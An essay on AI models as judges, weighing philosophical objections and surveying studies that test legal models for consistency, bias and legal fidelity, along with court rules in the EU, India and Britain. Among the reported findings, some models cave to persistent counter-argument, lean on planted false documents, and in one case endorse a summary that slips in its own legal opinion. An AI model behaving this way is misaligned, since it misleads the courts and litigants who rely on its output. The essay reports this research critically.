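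The stakes were still tiny compared with a prison sentence or the loss of a child. A small-claims court could learn more by letting people choose between waiting a year for a judge and getting a model's decision within a week, with a right of appeal. It could record who chose the model, who appealed and who paid without being chased. Businesses can already opt for an AI arbitrator in some construction disputes, but they usually have lawyers to advise them and less at stake personally than a parent in a custody case. Even if many people in the small-claims court chose the model, they might do so for speed, because a plumber waiting for £600 may care more about getting an answer soon than about who gives it.

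## Is a correct result enough if the decider has no moral point of view?

Suppose a legal model's judgments satisfied everyone, including litigants, politicians and professors, and a panel of retired judges could not tell them from an excellent colleague's. Some legal scholars think the model still should not judge. They object to what it is, or to how it reaches its decisions, so better decisions would not answer their objection.

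### A conscious point of view

Davis (2019), in *Artificial Wisdom?*, offers what he describes as the beginnings of an argument:

1. Legal and judicial practice requires moral judgement.
2. Moral judgement requires a first-person perspective, meaning a conscious point of view from which things matter.
3. AI cannot have a first-person perspective.
4. So AI cannot fully take over the work of lawyers and judges.

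The first premise is the safest, because even legal positivists can accept it. Davis cites one of the strictest, Joseph Raz, who compared morality to foreign law. A British court may sometimes have to apply Polish law, but that does not make Polish law part of British law. Likewise, a judge may have to apply moral standards that are not part of the law.

To support the second premise, Davis argues that values do not seem to be physical things that science can detect, so someone with a point of view has to identify them. People can give a program moral principles or examples of good decisions to learn from, but either way its morality comes from them. He expects such a program to repeat people's mistakes and to fall behind when values change. He adds that needing a point of view doesn't make morality a matter of opinion, because there may be right answers that only a conscious being can discern.

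The expected failures are in how the model performs, so a model that kept up with moral change and noticed its makers' mistakes would prove this part of the argument wrong. Values are not physical, but that doesn't mean only a conscious being can get them right. Numbers are not physical either, and a calculator adds them correctly without a point of view.

"Moral judgement" is also ambiguous. It can mean a good answer to a moral question, or the conscious act of evaluating something. A judge has to give good answers, but a machine without consciousness might be able to give them too. The conscious act requires a point of view, but it is less obvious that judging requires the conscious act if the answers would be just as good without it. Davis therefore needs to explain why a court owes the parties more than a good answer.

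He supports the third premise by arguing that everything computers do seems to have a physical explanation, while physical science has not yet explained consciousness, free will or the sense of being a single self. He also discusses John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols. His written replies fool native speakers, although he understands none of what he writes. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise simulate understanding without having any, but he did not claim that computers could never be conscious.

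Brains, like computers, are physical as far as anyone can tell, and science has not explained how they produce consciousness. If our inability to explain how a physical thing could be conscious were a good reason to deny that it is, we would have the same reason to deny that human judges are conscious. We are confident that other people are conscious mainly because they resemble us, and computers resemble us much less. That justifies doubt about machines, but not the claim that they cannot have a point of view. Davis accepts that they may one day have one.

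### The Martian and the syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) makes a different argument in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. He grants that a machine might be conscious and understand every word it writes. He imagines two judges. The Martian, adapted from an example by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, lives in a universe where physics determines everything. It knows where every particle is, and predicts the ink marks that a human judge would have made. The syntax monster predicts the same judgment, word for word, from statistical patterns in other texts.

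Each of them orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only tell him about particles, and the monster about patterns of characters. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could walk away "with a chuckle", because neither answer is even the right kind of thing to justify making him pay. The argument runs:

1. In any desirable legal system, a valid decision must rest on a *normative rationale*, a reason that at least tries to justify it.
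2. AI bases its decisions on correlations.
3. A correlation does not even try to justify a legal decision.
4. So AI cannot make valid decisions in such a system, even if its judgments match a good human judge's word for word.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi sets the standard very low. Even a judge who mechanically applies a bad rule meets it, because "there is a rule" is still an attempt at justification, so a legal positivist can accept the argument. The argument also permits many uses of AI. The syntax monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, since a forecast only has to be accurate. Traffic lights are permitted too, because the law, not the light, requires drivers to stop. But he would object to the payment orders that judges in some countries already copy from software into their judgments.

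Volokh, whose test relies on persuading experts, denies that the basis of a decision matters. He imagines Judge Hal, a program that contains the rules of law and instructions for applying them, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents. If Robby's opinions more often convince experts that the result follows the rules, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal. Readers can check published reasons for mistakes whoever wrote them. Later courts also rely on the published reasons, so judges can follow *Donoghue v Stevenson* without knowing Lord Atkin's private motives.

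Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that a decision must actually be based on the justification for it. Often several results are defensible, and the chosen one is then right partly because it was reached through a proper process.

Courts care about more than the published reasons. In November 1998 the House of Lords ruled that Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, had no immunity from extradition. It set the ruling aside a few weeks later because one of the judges had links to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. The Lords did not need to find actual bias or a flaw in the first panel's reasoning to order a new hearing. The new panel also denied Pinochet immunity, though on far fewer charges. But the case only partly supports Ebrahimi Afrouzi. Courts may worry about a judge's motives mainly because a biased judge is more likely to make errors that nobody can detect, and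 this concern would matter much less for a model known to decide well.

Human motives are also hidden and sometimes improper, as when sympathy seemed to sway judges towards the remorseful general and none mentioned it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that if human decisions also lack a proper rationale, this counts against human courts but does not strengthen the case for machines. That is logically correct, but somebody has to decide disputes, and if humans and machines fell short in the same way, it would be reasonable to choose whichever made better decisions. Ebrahimi Afrouzi finds juries harder to explain, since jurors give no reasons and may convict for different ones. He suggests that each juror at least has a reason, even if it stays secret, but is not sure this fully answers the objection.

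Ebrahimi Afrouzi's second premise is the most vulnerable. He says that data-driven AI never really decides and only predicts what people will regard as correct. That claim fits his example of a program that learns to flag hate speech by predicting what human moderators would flag. It is less clearly true of a model that works through a statute step by step and reaches an answer its developers did not expect.

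Ebrahimi Afrouzi warns against looking for human reasons among neurons, since reasoning happens at the level of conscious thought. A defender of AI can make a similar point. Training adjusts a model statistically, but the model may learn to apply rules as a result. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a judge's reasons for awarding damages need not concern either. He would resist the comparison, because he thinks an algorithm is reducible to the activity of its circuits in a way that human reasoning is not reducible to the activity of neurons. But many philosophers dispute this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with his statement that he assumes nothing about how brains work.

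Changing one detail of the case file at a time can show which facts a model responds to, but the Martian would pass this test too, because it would predict how each change would affect a human judge's decision. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether it applies the rule or only predicts what someone applying the rule would decide. They cannot yet do this reliably, but they may learn how.

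### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base their objection on democracy:

1. In a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be vulnerable to judgment. This is *role-reversibility*.
2. An AI is not vulnerable in this way. It cannot go to prison or lose its home.
3. So an AI should not judge people, even if it would do so better than a human.

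Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict knows that she could one day stand trial before other citizens, and may think "there but for the grace of God go I". The people are then ruling themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

Judges are often unlikely to end up in the position of the people they judge. American immigration judges must be citizens, so they decide whether to deport people without facing deportation themselves. Davis, who is sympathetic to the principle of reciprocity, notes that judges and criminal defendants come from such different groups that it has to be somewhat idealised. It may be enough that the judge lives under the law in general, but a judge who risks only a speeding fine may not understand what it is like to face deportation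 much better than a machine does.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, also rejects this argument, although he opposes machine judges for his own reasons. He thinks role-reversibility matters because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, role-reversibility might stop powerful people from imposing burdens they will never bear. If so, a model could be acceptable as long as the citizens and politicians who installed it had to live under its decisions.

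That reply works only if role-reversibility is valuable for its effects. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) call their reason for valuing it "deontic", meaning that it concerns duties, not consequences. On their view, people owe one another judgment by someone who shares their vulnerability, even if a machine would produce better results in every other respect.

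### Mercy and sincerity

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez also argue that role-reversibility encourages mercy, which they consider essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Volokh replies that a court can give compassionate judgments without a compassionate judge, and that the judgments are what it needs. Experts could compare human and model opinions for compassion as well as legal quality, and they might rate the model's higher. A prisoner whose sentence is cut from ten years to seven gets three more years of freedom whether or not the judge felt anything.

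A model that reaches correct results might still lack mercy, which seems to be a free decision to treat someone less harshly than they deserve. If a model took three years off every sentence when certain facts were present, lawyers would soon learn which facts mattered, and prisoners would expect the reduction as a right. The reduction would no longer quite be mercy, but it might be fairer, since a judge who shows mercy because she can imagine herself in the defendant's place will probably find that easier when the defendant resembles her.

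Volokh acknowledges the case for a human judge by quoting a song that Yuliy Kim wrote in 1968 for two lawyers who had defended Soviet critics of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The lawyer in the song looks at the judges, with their grey hair and families, and thinks people should be ashamed not to understand others like themselves. She understandably wants the judges to respond as human beings, but they failed to, even though they were human.

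Volokh accepts that a model cannot be sincere, because it has no "real views". But he thinks it will not be insincere in the way that worries people most, as when a judge rules for whichever side will help her win re-election. He also doubts that human judges can always say why they decided as they did, especially when they had to choose which witness to believe. He therefore wants the model to give reasons that support its decision, whether or not they describe how it got there.

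This deals with the danger of corrupt or self-serving judgments. It does not help a mother who has lost custody and wants whoever tells her the decision was hard to mean it. A model could also write that the decision was hard, but she might reasonably feel that nobody had said it to her.

### The "hard problem" of AI-made law

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguished the "easy" problems of explaining what the mind does from the "hard" problem of explaining why there is any experience at all. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, draws a similar distinction for law. Bias and secrecy in legal AI are "easy" problems, because people can at least imagine how to solve them. The hard problem is whether AI-made law could have the legitimacy of human law even if nothing was wrong with it. He regards the question as open. One argument that it could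 not goes as follows:

1. Part of what makes something law is that people respond to it as having moral force.
2. People respond to a text less in this way when they think AI wrote it, even if the words are identical.
3. So AI-made law may not be law in the full sense.

Avery compares this to two identical apples. If you picked up the second apple and had no sense that it was food, you might conclude that it was not really an apple. The evidence for the second premise comes from his earlier experiments on moral authority, in which a court's use of AI, even for research alone, reduced the authority of its ruling, although the ruling's text was the same in every version.

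The first premise is hard to accept. Someone who is convinced that an apple is made of wax will stop seeing it as food, but it will still be an apple. In 1920, many people would probably have given a ruling less authority if they thought a woman had written it. An experiment could have shown the same text losing its moral force, and the right conclusion would have been that the public was prejudiced. Avery's results do not show whether the preference for human authors is also a prejudice. That preference may also fade, as Volokh says early reactions to life insurance and in vitro fertilisation did. Avery acknowledges that the studies are few and are mostly surveys with modest samples.

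Avery has a better argument that does not depend on surveys. A woman goes to a small-claims court to contest a fine that she thinks an official issued by mistake. A machine could apply the rules perfectly to her statement and print a correct decision. But Avery, drawing on the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, says that in a hearing the court also promises her that someone will listen to her, explain what they made of her arguments, and take responsibility for the answer. If the court owes her this, it does so even if most people would be happy with the machine.

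### What a test could settle

Some of these arguments could fail because of new discoveries or better AI, while others depend mainly on what people owe one another:

| Why the model should not judge | What could undermine the objection |
|---|---|
| It has no conscious point of view | Evidence that an AI is conscious |
| It decides by correlation alone | Evidence that a model applies legal reasons |
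| The public gives its rulings less moral force | A change in public attitudes |
| It does not share the vulnerability of those it judges | A moral argument that judges need not share it |
| The litigant deserves a hearing before a person | A moral argument that a correct decision is enough |

The objections in the first two rows also have a moral part. Davis would lose his third premise if an AI were conscious. Even if it were not, someone would still have to explain why a correct decision from an unconscious machine wronged anybody. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would not be satisfied by a conscious AI unless it could also stand trial.

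No performance test can settle whether a litigant deserves a human judge. If two small-claims courts heard the same thousand cases, one with a human judge and the other with a model, and issued identical judgments, any test that scored the judgments would have to give both courts the same mark. Someone who believes that people owe one another a human hearing would still think the model's court had wronged all its litigants, including the winners. She already accepts that the model's decisions are perfect, so a better score could not change her mind. A survey could measure how many people agree with her, but it could not show whether they are right.

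A legal judgment resembles a diagnosis in some ways and an apology in others. If a model correctly tells a cyclist that her hip is broken, the diagnosis is as useful as a doctor's. But if the insurer of the van driver who hit her has a model write an apology and sends it in his name without telling him, he has not apologised to her, however good the letter is. In a dispute over whether someone paid an invoice, the parties mostly need the right answer. A parent who is about to lose custody of a child has a much stronger claim to an answer from a person.

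Even if the decider's moral point of view matters, a quick decision may matter more. A tenant living with damp might prefer a model's decision this month to a human hearing in two years. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls the choice between backlogs and AI judges a false dichotomy, because governments could pay for more judges. This is true for governments, but the tenant cannot appoint more judges and may still face that choice.

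The tenant's consent might make a difference, depending on who has the right to a human judge. If the right belongs to her, she can probably give it up, as businesses do when they choose an AI arbitrator. If human judges are part of how a democratic people governs itself, the public also has a stake, and her consent may not be enough.

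## How could a court test and limit a legal model without an agreed moral standard?

Tests can show whether a model the tenant might choose over a human judge is too erratic or too biased for anyone to want, but they cannot settle whether she has a right to a human judge. People who disagree about how long a burglar should spend in prison can still agree that his sentence should not depend on his surname or on the day the court ran the model.

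### Tests that need little moral agreement

The simplest test is to give a model the same file many times. Judges who decide at random can lose their jobs. In 2007 the Virginia Supreme Court removed Judge James Shull after he tossed a coin in a custody dispute. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested language models for similar randomness. They took 500 US federal appeals decided two to one and had a model reduce each to five paragraphs with the names changed. Then they asked each of three models 20 times per case which side should win, with the randomness setting at zero.

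| Model | Questions on which it backed both sides | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The middle column looks worse than it is, because one differing answer in 20 was enough for a case to count, and the cases were deliberately hard. But a legal expert who read pairs of opposing answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument. A litigant who received either answer would have seen a competent opinion and could not have known that the next run might go against her.

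Newer models seem steadier when a question is repeated or trivially changed. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study, tested nine of them on grading online content, not deciding cases, and found that such repeats and changes altered 2–9% of their verdicts on average. When another AI argued against a verdict for ten turns, the models changed 62–91% of their verdicts, mostly for the worse where a correct answer was known. A court should therefore also test a model against a persistent lawyer who has no new evidence.

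Human judges don't set a high standard for consistency. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate treated two similar cases alike 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. The cases were similar only in their recorded features, so some of the differences in treatment may have been justified. A court can test a model more strictly by giving it an identical file twice.

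A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports that, on one set of 30 questions about contracts, a model answered 24 consistently but got three of those 24 wrong. Testers should count consistent mistakes separately wherever the law gives a clear answer.

A court can test whether a model respects binding law by changing the law in the file and checking whether the result changes accordingly. GPT-5 followed the law in every case in Posner and Saran's car-accident experiment, but real files may contain outdated law. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 questions about European Union laws that repeal, extend or correct one another. They also made misleading changes to the documents, such as adding a false date or removing an exception. The models were allowed to disregard anything suspicious,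 but they relied on the altered documents too readily, and larger models were more prone to this. A court could plant a repealed statute in one side's brief and fail any model that applied it. This test works only where the law is settled, because the judges who decided *Brown* would have failed a test that penalised every departure from existing law.

The last of these tests checks whether a judgment's reasons support its result. Lawyers read the judgment with the result removed and say which result the reasons support. Three of the judges who heard the war-crimes appeal would have failed this test because they argued for conviction and then voted to acquit.

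Humans should probably do this reading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o marked three models' answers to the entrance exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It gave them 85, 90 and 88 points and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the human examiners found. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of 1,414 true-or-false questions about Korean court work, suggests that an AI reader is most likely to miss the omission of something legally essential. The 13 models tested were worst at noticing such omissions, averaging 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the best reached 0.61. One model accepted a summary that had the right conclusion but omitted the Supreme Court's answer to the lower court's reasoning.

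These tests can rule out a bad model, but passing them does not show that a model is good, because a model that gave every burglar the maximum sentence could pass them all.

### When is a trait irrelevant?

Testers can also change something that should not matter, such as the defendant's ethnicity, and see whether the decision changes. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind on court cases, in *LLMs on Trial*. They varied 65 features of the people and proceedings in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age and whether the trial was broadcast online. They gave the resulting 177,100 versions of the facts to 16 models.

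Changing one feature changed the sentence in more than 15% of cases on average. Some of that may be noise, since a model can give different answers to the same file. So the researchers also looked for shifts in a consistent direction. They found more of these than chance would explain in 14 of the 15 models they ran at the least random setting. When the defendant's sex affected the sentence, models were generally more lenient to women, and when household registration did, they were harsher to people from the countryside. Studies of real courts have found the same patterns.

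Models that came closer to the real sentences were also more biased, so anyone who tests models against past decisions risks favouring the more biased ones. The models still missed the real sentences by more than five years on average. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering.

A more recent test found much less bias. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) gave 11 models short accounts of decisions in ten fields, including criminal justice. Altering a person's name or race changed 2.2% of the decisions, less than the roughly 5% that changed when the researchers altered only punctuation or swapped in a synonym. Altering the prestige of a source changed 5.8%, and rewording the same facts changed 5.0%.

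The two results can be reconciled. Basu and Chakraborty's models chose between fixed options, so a small bias would often have left the choice unchanged. Hu and colleagues could detect such a bias because they measured sentences in months. A court that tests a sentencing model should therefore check the length of the sentence as well as whether the defendant goes to prison.

Both research teams had to decide in advance what was irrelevant. Basu and Chakraborty treated it as bias if a model gave more weight to a Harvard study than to one from a community college. But a judge who hears two experts disagree will often ask about their qualifications, and may be right to. Hu and colleagues left some crimes out of some comparisons because the law makes the feature being tested relevant to those crimes. For example, a defendant's occupation should not affect a sentence for assault, but it may matter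 a great deal in a bribery case.

The law or common sense offers some guidance in those examples, but sometimes the choice is plainly moral. English sentencing guidelines list being the sole or main carer of a dependant as a reason for leniency, while the US federal guidelines long described family responsibilities as "not ordinarily relevant". If a model gives a longer sentence when a tester removes the defendant's children from the file, it has shown proper mercy on the English view and bias on the US view. Even if changing only the defendant's sex had no effect, leniency to carers would give women shorter sentences on average, because more women than men care for children alone.

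The court could publish a list of traits in three groups: those the law forbids judges to consider, those it tells them to consider, and those it leaves open. The model would fail if changing a forbidden trait changed the sentence, and could fail if changing a required trait did not. For traits the law leaves open, the court would report how much the sentence changed and let people argue about it.

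### Scoring one burglary

Medicine has a similar problem when doctors disagree about the right answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators keep every doctor's original rating, report results separately for cases where doctors agreed and cases where they split, and say whether another defensible answer key would change the conclusion. A court could similarly report a separate score for each of its audiences, have panels with different outlooks review judgments without knowing who wrote them, and publish any weights it uses to combine the scores.

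In an invented case, Kelly, who is 23, broke into an empty house and stole £2,000 of jewellery, including a ring that had belonged to the owner's late mother. She has one earlier conviction for theft, pleaded guilty at once and is bringing up a two-year-old alone. The law allows up to five years in prison and requires the judge to take a third off the sentence for an early guilty plea. A model sentences her to 12 months.

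The court begins with the tests that need little moral agreement:

| Test | Who scores it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same file 100 times | Technical staff | Sentences vary by more than two months, or any run spares her prison |
| Change her name to suggest another ethnicity, 100 more runs | Technical staff | The average sentence shifts by more than chance would explain |
| Change the guilty plea to a conviction after a trial | Two lawyers | Any run still takes off the third |
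| Remove the sentence from the written reasons | Three lawyers | Two of them cannot tell that the reasons support about a year in prison |

If the model passes, four panels read its judgment mixed in with five that human judges wrote on the same file. Each panel scores every judgment from one to ten for how well it justifies the sentence. The court announces beforehand that the model fails if any panel scores the model's judgment more than one point below the average for the human ones.

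| Panel | Model | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| Retired judges | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Burglary victims | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| People who have served a sentence | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Randomly chosen citizens | 6.7 | 6.0 |

The model fails because of the third panel's scores, which a single overall score would have hidden. With equal weights, the human judges lead by 6.20 to 6.15. If retired judges get 40% of the weight and the other panels 20% each, the model leads by 6.36 to 6.32. Both averages make the model and the human judges look about equally good, although people with direct experience of prison thought the model's judgment far worse.

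Their comments might explain why. Perhaps the model's output mentioned the child in one line and left out who would look after her. The court can test whether the child affected the sentence by running the model on the same file with all mention of her removed. If the sentence is still 12 months, she made no difference, and the court can ask its judges whether they want a model that ignores her.

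The court would repeat this test on a few hundred cases, because one is not enough to condemn a model. The one-point limit is also a moral choice, because it lets any panel veto a model that the other three prefer. Someone who thinks former prisoners should not have a veto can object to the limit, but only because the court published the rule and the scores.

### What evaluators have measured so far

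Nobody in Britain appears to test legal AI this thoroughly. Sargeant (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI in British administrative, civil and family justice in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a report for the Nuffield Foundation, which funds research on justice. She found 45 tools in use or in development, only a small minority of which had a published evaluation. The evaluators mostly asked staff how much time the tools saved them and whether they liked the output.

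The evaluations Sargeant found rarely measured fairness, whether people understood what had happened to them, or whether some groups did worse than others. She found no study of the effects on anyone in Britain whose case went through an AI-assisted process. Judicial guidance relies on human oversight as the main safeguard, yet none of the evaluations examined whether that oversight works. She notes that the tools in use are mostly general-purpose commercial models that outsiders cannot inspect, while researchers increasingly study other tools.

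Some of these gaps would be cheap to fill. A week after the hearing, someone could ask Kelly why she got 12 months and how she could appeal. If defendants sentenced with a model's help answered worse than others, or if the gap appeared only among those who speak little English, the court would have learned something that no survey of its staff could reveal. (Sargeant's review did not cover criminal cases, though she expects its findings to apply there too.)

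### Who sorts the mechanical cases from the moral ones?

Test results could help a court decide how much to let a model do. A popular compromise would give the model mechanical, low-stakes cases, such as unpaid parking fines, and allow the losing party to appeal to a human. Someone would then have to decide which cases are mechanical. A parking case that looks mechanical may not be if the driver explains that he stopped because his passenger was having a seizure.

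Bail decisions in Texas show why a program would struggle to separate routine cases from exceptional ones. Manchanda and colleagues found that formulas with at most five steps could reproduce at least 85% of the decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates, once they set aside cases that no good simple formula explained. These exceptions made up 2% to 33% of each magistrate's cases. Every exception in a sample the researchers read involved a clerical error, charges in another county, or personal details that the magistrate had mentioned but the database did not contain. A sorting program with the same database would have marked these cases as routine.

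A case can be predictable without being morally simple. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or under. Each may have followed a simple but different rule for young defendants, and choosing between those rules is a moral decision.

Basu and Chakraborty tried a more mechanical design, in which the model only extracts the facts and a fixed set of rules makes the decision. This roughly halved the effect of irrelevant changes for the typical model, though it made GPT-5.2 worse. They concede that fixed rules cannot handle cases the rule-writers did not foresee, so the driver with the sick passenger would still be fined.

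A right of appeal lets losing parties point out some of the cases wrongly marked as mechanical, but it helps only those who know about it and have the energy to use it. A court could also check at random. It might take 500 of 10,000 cases marked as mechanical and give them to human judges who have not seen the model's answers. If the judges found a real moral question in 15 of them, the court could estimate that about 300 of the 10,000 cases raised one.

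#### A human makes the final decision

Most official rules take this approach. The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. This classification brings duties such as human oversight. The Act's preamble adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". But Article 6 lets developers make the first assessment of their own products. A developer may conclude that its product is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, as long as it documents the assessment.

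India has proposed more detailed limits. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), released for comment in June, would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment". They separate "adjudicatory" work, which applies law to facts to determine someone's rights, from "administrative" work such as scheduling and calculating fees. According to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026), they would forbid the use of AI to pass sentence or assess a witness's credibility. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Can Assist, Not Decide Cases, Says SC Draft Rules* (2026) reports that courts would audit every tool at least once a year and could suspend one after a violation. The rules were still a draft in late November, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026).

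Under the Indian draft, judges on court committees would do the sorting, which is better than leaving it to the seller. But the draft's requirement that officials take reasonable care to verify AI output is weak, because the official who uses a tool may skip this by recording a reason in writing.

Under official guidance in England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for whatever they issue in their own name. Sargeant reports that judges have had Microsoft's Copilot since April 2025, and that in September a tax judge became the first to confirm in a reported decision that he had used it. Copilot summarised the parties' documents, and he made the evaluative judgments himself. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, uses Copilot to look for inconsistencies in his draft judgments. Dame Victoria Sharp, another senior judge, sees gains in efficiency and access to justice, but warns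 that poorly regulated AI could undermine the human side of judicial reasoning.

In Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, accepts that AI can help judges work through the many documents in a complex fraud case. But he argues that it cannot empathise with people and their failings, and that in judging, "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important". He also thinks people will accept defeat less readily from a machine.

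Experiments partly support Sumption's last point, although people rated a court just as highly when a human only glanced at the algorithm's recommendation. His point about emotional response is harder to assess. A judge's sympathy may draw her attention to Kelly's child, but sympathy also seems to have helped the remorseful general. Sumption's argument is therefore a good reason to have someone in the room who can respond to Kelly, but it doesn't show that the response will be reliable.

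Even when a judge signs every decision, she still sorts the cases by how much time she gives each draft. If she has 40 drafts to approve in a morning, she will read the ones that look difficult and skim the rest, so a moral question in an ordinary-looking draft may get no human attention.

The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira proposes a stricter line between helping a judge and replacing one. Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) summarises his view that a court's authority depends on reasons a human judge has written and can defend. A court could apply this by having the judge write down her decision and main reasons before she sees the model's draft. That would take up much of the time the model was meant to save, so the court might do it only for a random sample of cases and see how often the draft would have changed her mind.

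#### Several independent systems

A court could instead have three models from different developers decide each case, and send the cases they disagree on to a human. *Jagged Judges* offers some support for this, since disagreement among models predicted which verdicts would change under pressure better than any other measure that took little compute.

The scheme works only if the models make different mistakes. If each model is wrong in 10% of cases, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in one case in 1,000. If they make the same mistakes, it could be one in ten. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results, three models agreed with one another on 70–79% of answers, although each agreed with the court only about half the time, which suggests that their mistakes overlapped. The summaries may have favoured one side by accident, or the models may have learned the same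 patterns from similar texts. Three models trained on the case law of 1953 would probably have agreed that segregated schools were lawful, so no human would have seen the case.

#### A ban

Sargeant reports that Scotland's court service does not use AI for judicial decisions and is not considering it. Keeping AI out of these decisions protects litigants from a bad model but also denies them a good one, and it doesn't stop their lawyers from using AI to write the arguments.

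A ban on AI judging also requires someone to define judging. TriBench-Ko tested whether models would accept statements that went beyond an assistant's role. The best models usually rejected them, but GPT-4o accepted a supposed summary that argued a different legal result would have been more balanced. A judge who relied on that summary would have received an opinion presented as a description.

Even scheduling can decide what happens to someone. India's draft forbids AI to decide a case alone but lets it help set the order in which courts hear cases. If a program keeps moving a father's hearing down the list, he may go six months without seeing his daughter, even though no judge decided that he should.
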